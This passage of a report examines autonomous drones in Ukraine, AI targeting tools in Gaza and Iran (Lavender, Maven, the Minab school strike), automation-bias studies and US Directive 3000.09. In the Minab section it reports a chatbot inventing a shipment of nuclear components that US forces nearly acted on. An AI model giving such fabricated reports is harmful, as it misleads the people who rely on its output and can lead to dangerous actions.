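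Swarms would remove the need for a pilot per drone. CSIS found only small-scale experiments in early 2025, and no swarm whose drones could truly make decisions together. More recently, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy has been building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). If all 64 drones reached their targets within the same minute, one operator would have less than a second on average to approve each attack. The army would have to use more operators, spread the attacks out or accept approvals made without time to assess each attack.

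Defence against incoming drones leaves even less time. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) describes more than a dozen AI-guided gun turrets near Kyiv that fire at jet-powered attack drones on their final approach. A drone flying at 500 km/h covers the last kilometre in about seven seconds, in which a gunner would have to notice it, aim and fire. This is a strong argument for letting a machine fire at unmanned aircraft, but not for letting one choose which truck to hit, because an attacker making that choice can usually wait.

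### The cable that keeps the pilot

Fibre-optic drones are the best evidence that jamming alone does not force an army to replace human pilots with software. The drone carries a spool of glass fibre, thinner than fishing line, that unwinds behind it. Video and commands travel through the fibre, so radio jammers have no effect on them, and the picture stays clear until impact, even when the drone is behind a hill. The drone also emits no radio signal, so radio detectors miss it. Russia began using these drones in large numbers in 2024, and Ukraine followed.

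The fibre also has drawbacks. The spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives or a larger battery. The line can snag on trees or break, and its length limits the range, typically to between ten and a few tens of kilometres, so it cannot be used on drones that fly hundreds of kilometres. Every fibre-optic drone still needs a trained pilot for the whole flight.

To counter jamming at short range, an army can control a drone by cable or fit it with a module that follows a marked target. Either way, a person picks the target. The only cases where jamming gives armies a good reason to let machines choose targets are those where neither method works, such as long flights or targets that nobody can mark before the link fails. The shortage of pilots is the more general pressure to hand over decisions, and a cable does not relieve it.

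### Reported attacks without a pilot

The earliest well-known claim of an autonomous attack comes from Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that weapons including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a quadcopter loitering munition, had pursued and attacked convoys of forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated in 2020. The panel said the weapons' programming let them attack without a data link to an operator. Many newspapers reported this as the first time a robot had decided to kill someone.

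The panel named the Kargu-2 together with remotely piloted aircraft, and did not establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone or was choosing its own targets that day. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised the drone's autonomous features, but after the report its chief executive said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. A company has reason to exaggerate autonomy to customers and to play it down when the United Nations is asking questions, so neither statement is strong evidence of how autonomous the drone was.

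Kokhanovskyy made a more direct claim in June 2026, when he told *New Scientist* that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front in a "Terminator mode" two years earlier (Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*). The software was to attack everything it found in a given area. He said the drones had no video and no link of any kind (AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*). His company has not repeated the test.

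The evidence for the deaths is thin. Piloted drones flew over afterwards and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). Nobody saw them die, so shells, mines or other drones could have killed them, and the only named witness sells drones. After interviewing Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, CSIS wrote in early 2025 that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, so either the people it interviewed did not mention the test or the claim is inflated. A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems. If the test happened as described, it could be lawful only if the army had good grounds to think that everyone in the area was an enemy fighter and that none would surrender.

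In the best-documented case, a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators think that operators directed the drone to the station and that its software then looked for propane tanks to hit. The drone failed to get round a nearby building. Bondar, quoted in The Insider, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

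Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, gives reasons to think no pilot was involved. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and a group of about six, including the one that killed the three people, transmitted no radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside such drones. The software was unencrypted, so they could see the stored pictures of the terrain and the kinds of object the system had learned to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. It does not sell them in Russia, but resellers elsewhere do.

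This evidence is much stronger than the evidence from Libya. Its main weakness is that Ukrainian officials supplied nearly all of it. They showed reporters two similar drones that had failed to explode, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

Even if every detail is right, people made the worst decision when they chose the petrol station, which is a civilian object unless an army is using it for military purposes. The software chose which part of it to hit. Whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon may depend on whether "the tanks at this petrol station" is a specific group of targets selected by a person, the same question that Tan raised about the scattered tanks. Responsibility is easier to assign, because whoever sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city can answer for the deaths, and so can that person's commanders.

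The attack was not isolated. Ukrainian forces first shot down AI-equipped Molniyas in late June (sUAS News, *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time*, 2026), and Zakharchenko reported mass use by 3 July (*AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, 2026). Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that the country is testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. No deaths have been reported. Meduza notes that until now both armies have used machine vision at scale only to follow targets that an operator had already chosen.

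All three cases are hard to confirm because a drone that can work with or without a pilot leaves the same wreckage either way. If the drone had no link to a pilot, the only recording of the flight, if one existed, was on a chip destroyed in the explosion.

### An arms race in four boxes

Suppose two armies, A and B, each decide whether to let drones choose targets or have a pilot choose the target of every attack. In this made-up example, an army that lets drones choose gains 4 points of military advantage but loses 1 through accidents, such as strikes on its own troops. It also does 5 points of harm to the other army. Each box gives A's result first.

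| | B keeps pilots | B adopts autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps pilots** | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| **A adopts autonomy** | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

If B keeps its pilots, A does better by adopting autonomy (3 rather than 0). If B adopts autonomy, A still does better by adopting it (−2 rather than −5). B faces the same choice, so both adopt and end up with −2, although both would have preferred the 0 they could have had by keeping pilots. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither army is reckless or misunderstands the danger.

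In general, let *a* be the advantage from autonomy, *r* the adopter's own risk and *d* the harm to the enemy. Both armies adopt and regret it when

$$a > r \quad \text{and} \quad d > a - r$$

The trap disappears if autonomy brings little advantage. If *a* is 0.5 instead of 4, an army that adopts autonomy loses half a point whatever the other side does, so both sides keep their pilots even without a treaty. Here *a* measures the advantage over the best piloted alternative, so it is small if a fibre-optic drone, or one that follows a marked target, does nearly as well as a drone that finds its own target. Valle's report describes full autonomy as possible but hardly desirable militarily, which suggests that *a* was fairly small in June 2026. Better swarms or a worse shortage of pilots would raise *a*.

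Restraint can also survive a large advantage if each army can see what the other is doing. Suppose the armies choose again every month, the war has a 90% chance of lasting another month, and each keeps its pilots until it catches the other cheating, after which both adopt for good. A cheat gains 3 a month until the other side notices and loses 2 a month from then on. If detection takes *n* months, cheating does not pay as long as

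$$3\,(1 - 0.9^n) \le 2 \times 0.9^n, \quad \text{or} \quad 0.9^n \ge 0.6$$

This holds for up to four months. From the fifth month on, the early gains outweigh the later losses.

Events in Zaporizhzhia suggest that detection within four months is possible. Ukraine says that Russia began testing the drones there in May, Ukrainian specialists had found similar wreckage before the July attack, and the public had a detailed account by 24 August. But the investigators were lucky that some drones failed to explode and that their software was readable (Katola, 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*). Ukrainian companies encrypt their drones' software so that Russia cannot copy it, and this would also stop investigators from reading it. An army could also make an autonomous drone look piloted by fitting an antenna that the drone never uses. False alarms are a problem too, because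 a drone that has lost contact with its pilot on the final approach looks much like one that never had a pilot. An army that mistook the first for the second would end a restraint that both sides were observing.

The two armies in Ukraine also differ. If the smaller army gains 4 points from autonomy and the larger one only 0.5, the smaller army adopts it and the larger one does not. The smaller army then gets 3 points, compared with 0 under mutual restraint, so it has no reason to sign an agreement unless the other side offers something more. In the real war, Russia is also testing such drones, so its commanders evidently see some advantage in them, perhaps because Ukrainian jamming and drone detectors work.

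Amy McAuliffe fears that these incentives will lead armies to remove humans from targeting altogether (*Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, 2026). LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("It is already impossible to stop the development", 2026) is an interview with Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes AI guidance for drones and would lose business if development stopped. The payoff table supports the title's claim only when autonomy offers a large advantage and cheating is hard to detect. Armies can influence both conditions, for instance by buying more fibre and training more pilots.

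## Target lists in Gaza and Iran: what human approval achieves

Targeting-support systems leave the decision to attack with people, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover them. Israel has used such systems in the Gaza war that began in October 2023, and the United States used one to choose targets for its opening strikes on Iran in February 2026. Both armed forces respond to criticism of the software by saying that people decide what to attack. That may well be true, but human approval protects civilians only if the person approving a strike would notice a bad target and refuse it.

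### From data to a list

Armies publish little about these systems, but the work usually runs in roughly this order:

1. The army collects records such as intercepted calls, drone video, satellite pictures and databases of known military sites.
2. Software links the records to a particular person or place.
3. It gives each one a label or a score, for instance for how closely a man's phone use resembles that of known fighters.
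4. It ranks the results and drops those below a threshold.
5. An analyst reviews each proposal that remains.
6. Planners choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians, and a commander approves or rejects the strike.

People shape the list well before the review in step 5, because they pick the examples the software learns from and set the threshold. Suppose 2,000 people score 90 or more out of 100, and 8,000 score 80 or more. An officer who lowers the threshold from 90 to 80 adds 6,000 names without any new intelligence, all of which the software rates as less likely targets than the first 2,000.

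The review catches some kinds of error much better than others. An analyst who reads the intelligence behind a proposal may notice that the software has confused two men with the same name. But if a database wrongly lists a building as a barracks, an analyst who checks the proposal against that database will not find the error.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures to bomb. The Israeli military acknowledged it on its website in November 2023, describing a system that uses automatic tools to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the armed forces, had already told an Israeli newspaper that the machine produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, where the military had previously produced about 50 a year.

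Lavender lists people. Most of what the public knows about its use comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers, all anonymous, made these allegations:

- Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and the list reached 37,000 names, as Fortune (2024) summarises.
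- The army approved wide use of Lavender after an intelligence unit checked a random sample and found it about 90% accurate, according to Ynetnews.
- Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male, according to an extract in Longreads (2024).
- The army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. For a senior Hamas official it allowed more than 100, Common Dreams reports.
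- It usually attacked these men at home at night with their families present, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. A program called "Where's Daddy?" sent an alert when a man came home.

The Israeli military denied the central claim. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said it does not use an AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict who is one, and that analysts must examine each target independently. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also told the *Guardian* that it strikes only military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions.

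The army's and the officers' accounts partly agree. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, notes that in both accounts software assembles information and a person then looks at the result. They differ on what that person did, but they could both be true, because the army described what its procedures require and the officers described what they say happened in the first weeks of the war.

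The allegation about permitted deaths has since gained the most support. In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged changing its rules after the Hamas attack but said they remained lawful. Commanders, not Lavender, set this limit, which is an exchange rate like those in Arkin's table. Even a perfectly accurate target list would have led to many civilian deaths under that order.

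Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. According to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, the evidence points to speed more than accuracy, but outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless the army opens its systems. The army has not done so, so the 37,000 names, the 10% error rate and the 20 seconds remain allegations.

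If the first two figures are right, Lavender wrongly listed about 3,700 people. The officers reportedly sampled the list itself, so their 90% already accounts for how rare fighters are in the population, unlike the classifier's 90% in the town of 10,000 people. The officers' figure would still become too high if the army later lowered the threshold, and it also depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant. One of Abraham's sources said the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom the source did not consider fighters. Confirming that a target is male would not catch the error when a man is wrongly listed.

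### Maven and the first day of the war with Iran

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google later withdrew from the project, and the data company Palantir now supplies its successor, the Maven Smart System. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Maven combines intelligence from many sources in one program, where planners can build a strike by clicking and dragging. It also takes in data from language models such as Anthropic's Claude.

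Klare reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on every strike (The Yeshiva World, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, 2026).

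### The school in Minab

On that first day, 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher. President Trump first blamed Iran, but within two weeks The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. The furthest any commander has gone was in May, when Admiral Brad Cooper testified that the attack "correlated" with an American strike (Lotz, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, 2026).

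The school stands next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and US databases listed the site as military. By 2017, the school apparently had separate entrances and was walled off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review told Bloomberg that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database (Torpey, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026)). Three sources also told CNN about repeated, more general calls to re-check old intelligence on Iran, which senior officers reportedly ignored (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before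 deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).

Bloomberg's sources also said the site went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. They said some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is unclear why they thought it would. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site before the launch, after deep cuts to the teams that do this work. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault.

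This evidence supports only a limited role for AI. People entered the false label, and it was years old when Maven processed it. In March, Semafor's sources blamed humans. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, a Dutch legal analysis, concludes that Claude was unlikely to be the primary cause. Bloomberg's later account fits this, because relying too much on software is also a human error.

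No one has shown that Maven was necessary for the strike. Planners working by hand from the same database would have found the same label. They would have taken hours to compile a list that Maven helped to produce in minutes, and someone might have used that time to check a recent image of the site. However, an analyst did look at the site in 2019, and this had no effect on the list.

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believes a human made the final decision, though this was his own assessment and not a finding of the inquiry. If he is right, the approval process included the human decision that the Pentagon promises, and two missiles still hit a school.

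The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. In its view, US forces had not done "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military objective, and had acted recklessly while aware of a substantial risk. Attackers have this duty to verify whether or not software produced their target list. The finding also weakens the idea that nobody can be blamed when software is used, since officers who knew their intelligence was old and attacked anyway can be held responsible for taking that risk.

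Holding them to account is harder because the Pentagon has most of the evidence. It did not reply to the UN mission. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked what part Maven had played, but they had received no public answer by late September. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not published them by 23 October, and Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections.

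In another case, Torpey reports, the false information came from a chatbot used by a US special operations analyst. The chatbot made up a cargo of nuclear weapon components bound for Iran on a Chinese-flagged ship, which US forces nearly boarded.

### How much time a reviewer has

Let *N* be the number of targets, *R* the number of reviewers, *H* the hours each of them has for reviewing, and *k* the number of people who must check each target. The average time for one check is

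$$t = \frac{R \times H}{k \times N}$$

Suppose 40 analysts split 1,000 targets over one 12-hour shift. They have 480 hours in total, or about 29 minutes per target. If two analysts must check each target, each check gets about 14 minutes. A commander who had to approve all 1,000 within 24 hours, without sleeping, would have about 86 seconds for each.

The staffing figures are invented, because the Pentagon has not disclosed the real ones. An army that starts a war can prepare most of its first day's list in advance. With ten days of preparation, the same 40 analysts would have almost five hours per target, which is plenty of time to compare two satellite pictures and look at a map. Bloomberg's sources say that the pace of the strikes left less time for extra confirmations. That pace is a better excuse for an error about a missile launcher that moved that morning than for one about a building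 that had been a separate school for nine years.

The same formula applies to the Gaza figures. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes per name, a team of 20 working eight-hour days would need about 39 days. At two hours per name, the same team would need 463 days. An army with a list that long could therefore review every name briefly but not thoroughly, unless it employed far more analysts or attacked fewer people.

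Armies buy the software partly to employ fewer people. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people in a US Army corps using Maven had matched the output of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the number of reviewers falls in the same proportion and the number of targets stays the same, the time available for each check falls by 99%.

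### The Patriot shootings of 2003

More time helps only if reviewers are willing to doubt the machine. US Army crews learned this with the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado jet returning to base. The software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the signal that should have identified it as friendly did not get through. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They thought a missile was coming at them and fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

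On 2 April another battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the crew received an order to bring the launchers to readiness, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in an F/A-18. People died in both incidents, although the first crew was in the loop and the second was on the loop.

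The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq fired few missiles, so even very rare misclassifications were likely to kill someone. The crews were supposed to catch these errors, but their training had taught them not to expect any.

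### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. The gauges were always right, and half the students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action that the gauges contradicted, the students who had it followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

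In two experiments by Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), a total of 558 participants saw a quick series of pictures marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then had to say which kind one of the pictures had been, and whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then gave random advice, and they could change their answers. When the advice contradicted their answer, most changed it, and accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. The participants had formed their own view before getting the advice, which many designers recommend as a protection against automation bias.

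Experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

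Radiologists can also learn from later tests whether a patient had cancer, but an officer who approves a strike may never find out that the man it killed was a civilian. Targeting officers may therefore learn less from experience than radiologists do.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) ran the largest study to use a military task, surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side. After they answered, some received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the stated competence of the adviser also affected how often people changed their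 answers.

A short course on AI could therefore make a wary officer overconfident. The staff who expected Maven to catch stale records fit this pattern, if Bloomberg's sources are right. But Horowitz and Kahn tested members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. Trained officers might be more careful, although the Patriot crews were also trained.

### Could the software protect civilians?

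According to The Conversation, supporters of these systems argue that they make strikes more accurate and reduce casualties. Software can compare every target with every available record, and it doesn't get tired. One Israeli officer told the *Guardian* that they had more trust in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This applies Arkin's argument about anger to intelligence work.

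People also make mistakes when the machine is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew believed it was diving towards them.

The changes made after Minab show how a targeting system might better protect civilians. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes, and Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases.

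A good warning system would also give analysts more time for doubtful targets. Suppose it flags 50 of the 1,000 targets. The 40 analysts could spend two hours on each of those and still have 24 minutes for each of the other 950. But they might approve the 950 without checking them properly because the software hadn't flagged them. If the system misses a school, the analysts may be less likely to find it than they would have been without the system.

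Whether the tools protect civilians also depends on how armies use the time the tools save. They can check each target more carefully or attack more targets. An officer quoted by Common Dreams defended accepting errors by saying that a war leaves no time to examine every target, which suggests that at least part of the Israeli army chose to attack more targets.

Armies could test the claim of greater accuracy fairly easily. Airports check their baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images, and an army could similarly add known civilian sites to a target list and count how many the reviewers reject. The ordinary rejection rate is much less informative, because a very low rate could mean either that the software is excellent or that the reviewers aren't checking. The Pentagon could also run its list from 28 February through the new version of Maven to see whether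 it flags the school, and how many genuine military sites it also flags. In an exercise, it could give planning teams the same data, time and number of targets, randomly choose half the teams to use Maven, and compare the teams' errors.

Counting deaths in real wars is a weaker test. At about the time Israel reportedly began using Lavender widely, it also raised the number of civilians its officers could put at risk, so deaths could have risen even if the software made targeting more accurate. Separating the two effects would require the target lists, the approval logs and the orders on permitted harm, which neither Israel nor the United States has opened to outsiders.

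## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has governed how the US armed forces design, test, approve and use autonomous weapons since November 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It covers only weapons, so its approval process does not apply to a targeting-support system such as Maven.

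The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each attack, though many people believe it does one or the other. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked in the Pentagon's office for defence against drones, said that existing policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls this "simply wrong". A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news report, still cited the directive as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

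The directive sets out how to get autonomous weapons approved. US forces may well keep a person in the loop for most attacks, but the directive doesn't require it.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". A commander can exercise this judgment before launch, for instance by studying a valley, choosing a time when no civilians are there and sending in a munition that picks its own targets.

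Some of the supporting rules are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or ask the operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status, and know how to switch its functions on and off. These limits resemble the ones the ICRC wants, but the ICRC wants states to agree on some of them by treaty, while the directive lets the commander set the limits on time and area.

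The vague wording is reasonable in one respect, because a gun that has seven seconds to stop a missile and a drone that circles over a city for an hour need different amounts of supervision. A rule strict enough for the drone would make the gun useless. But it is hard to name a weapon that would clearly fail the test, because anyone who wants to field one can describe the planning people do beforehand and call it appropriate.

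The rule on failures is just as flexible. Designers must minimise the chance of unintended attacks, which the glossary defines as reducing it to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Simpson and Müller wanted governments to set this kind of tolerance level for robots, but the directive does not give a number.

### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

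Several kinds of weapon are exempt, and a few fall outside the directive altogether. The examples below are invented.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank an operator has picked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles while a sailor watches | No | It defends a crewed ship against objects, under supervision |
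| Sentry gun that fires by itself at people near a base while a guard watches | Yes | The exemption for defence covers attacks on equipment, not on people |
| Jammer that picks out enemy radars by itself and disrupts them | No | It uses no lethal or physical force and affects only equipment |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks the tanks it finds | Yes | No operator has selected the tanks |
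| Naval mine, or a program that attacks computer networks | No | The directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons |

The exemption for defensive guns makes sense because the crew has little time to react and the targets are missiles or drones. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, said cyber weapons were exempt because other policies already governed them (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

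The armed service that wants a weapon first decides whether the weapon needs a review. If the service decides the weapon is exempt, the directive calls for it to document why. A working group of Pentagon officials can advise on borderline cases, but only if the service asks.

This decision also depends on intention. A drone counts as semi-autonomous if the service does not intend it to choose its own targets in any mode, even if its software could. The working definition agreed in Geneva depends on capability, so the same drone could count as an autonomous weapon under that definition. Commanders may not start using an exempt drone in a way that would need approval. But if the difference is a software setting, as it nearly is for some Ukrainian guidance modules, only members of the unit that broke this rule are likely to notice.

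### One drone's path to approval

In a hypothetical case, the US Army wants a loitering munition called Merlin that flies to a square ten kilometres on each side, searches for up to 30 minutes and dives onto the first air-defence vehicle it recognises. Enemy jamming will probably cut its radio link, so nobody confirms the target.

Under the directive's flow chart, the Army must submit Merlin for senior review because no earlier approval covers it, it does not defend a base, ship or vehicle, and it uses lethal force. This review must happen before formal development, which begins only after a preliminary design review, so engineers can build and fly early prototypes before any senior official has considered the idea.

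At the first review, the three officials check seven things. Merlin's designers would have to show that a planner can set the square and the time limit, and that Merlin breaks off if it can no longer determine its position. They would have to explain how the design accounts for risks to things it should not hit, such as a fuel lorry shaped like a missile launcher. They would also need protections against malfunction and tampering, and plans for realistic testing and for following the Pentagon's five AI principles. Lawyers would have to complete a preliminary legal review.

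The second review covers mostly the same issues but requires evidence instead of plans. Testers must have tried Merlin against an enemy who adapts, for example by using decoys. Crews must have training, engineers must be able to reprogram the system quickly to correct bad behaviour, and the legal review must be final.

The Army must repeat both reviews if it later wants Merlin to attack targets that differ "substantially" from the approved ones. Supply trucks clearly do, since civilians drive them. It is less clear whether a new recognition algorithm for the same air-defence vehicles would require new reviews, and again the Army makes the initial decision.

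The directive asks for "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, and leaves the figure to others. If Merlin makes no mistakes in *n* independent test missions, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below *p* when

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

Testers need about 300 missions without an error to show that Merlin attacks the wrong object in fewer than one mission in 100, and about 3,000 to show fewer than one in 1,000. Nobody will fly 3,000 live missions with a munition that destroys itself, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulations, or from captive flights in which the drone picks targets but doesn't dive. A simulation contains only the decoys and lorries that its programmers thought of. Each software update may also invalidate earlier results, so the directive requires further testing to make sure that changes have not weakened critical safety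 features.

In a case of "urgent military need", any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. Under a waiver, the department must still test the weapon and design it to allow for human judgment, but senior officials no longer meet to check whether it has done so.

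### Who can see whether the process works

Outsiders can't tell whether this process has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had been through the senior review, according to a report cited in Human Rights Watch's criticism of the 2023 version (2023). When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. Reporters learned no more that autumn, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

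The silence has several possible explanations. The services may have had few weapons that needed a review, or the Pentagon may have reviewed some and kept the results secret. The services may also have designed their weapons to fit the exemptions, in which case the directive would have influenced the designs without a single review.

Congress can find out more than the public can. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. In October 2026, Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, reported that the Pentagon's AI projects do not always closely follow its own guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The projects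 they surveyed included weapons with target recognition. The auditors could establish this because they could question officials, but a critical report does not oblige the Pentagon to withdraw a weapon.

Other major powers have published less. Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, from November 2024, uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight", and wider British policy calls for "meaningful human control" through involvement suited to the context, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Because the involvement depends on the context, the British policy gives officials about as much room as the American word "appropriate" does, though it sounds stricter. China has said in position papers that such weapons should stay under human control. Russia accepts human control in principle but insists that each state choose its own form of it. Neither country has published an approval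 procedure to compare with the directive's flow chart, so outsiders cannot tell which of their weapons would need a senior official's signature.

### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required the Pentagon to review the directive every year after that.

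The Pentagon does not appear to have released an update by early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. Officials may have revised the rules without publishing the changes. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues, so even a new public directive might be incomplete.

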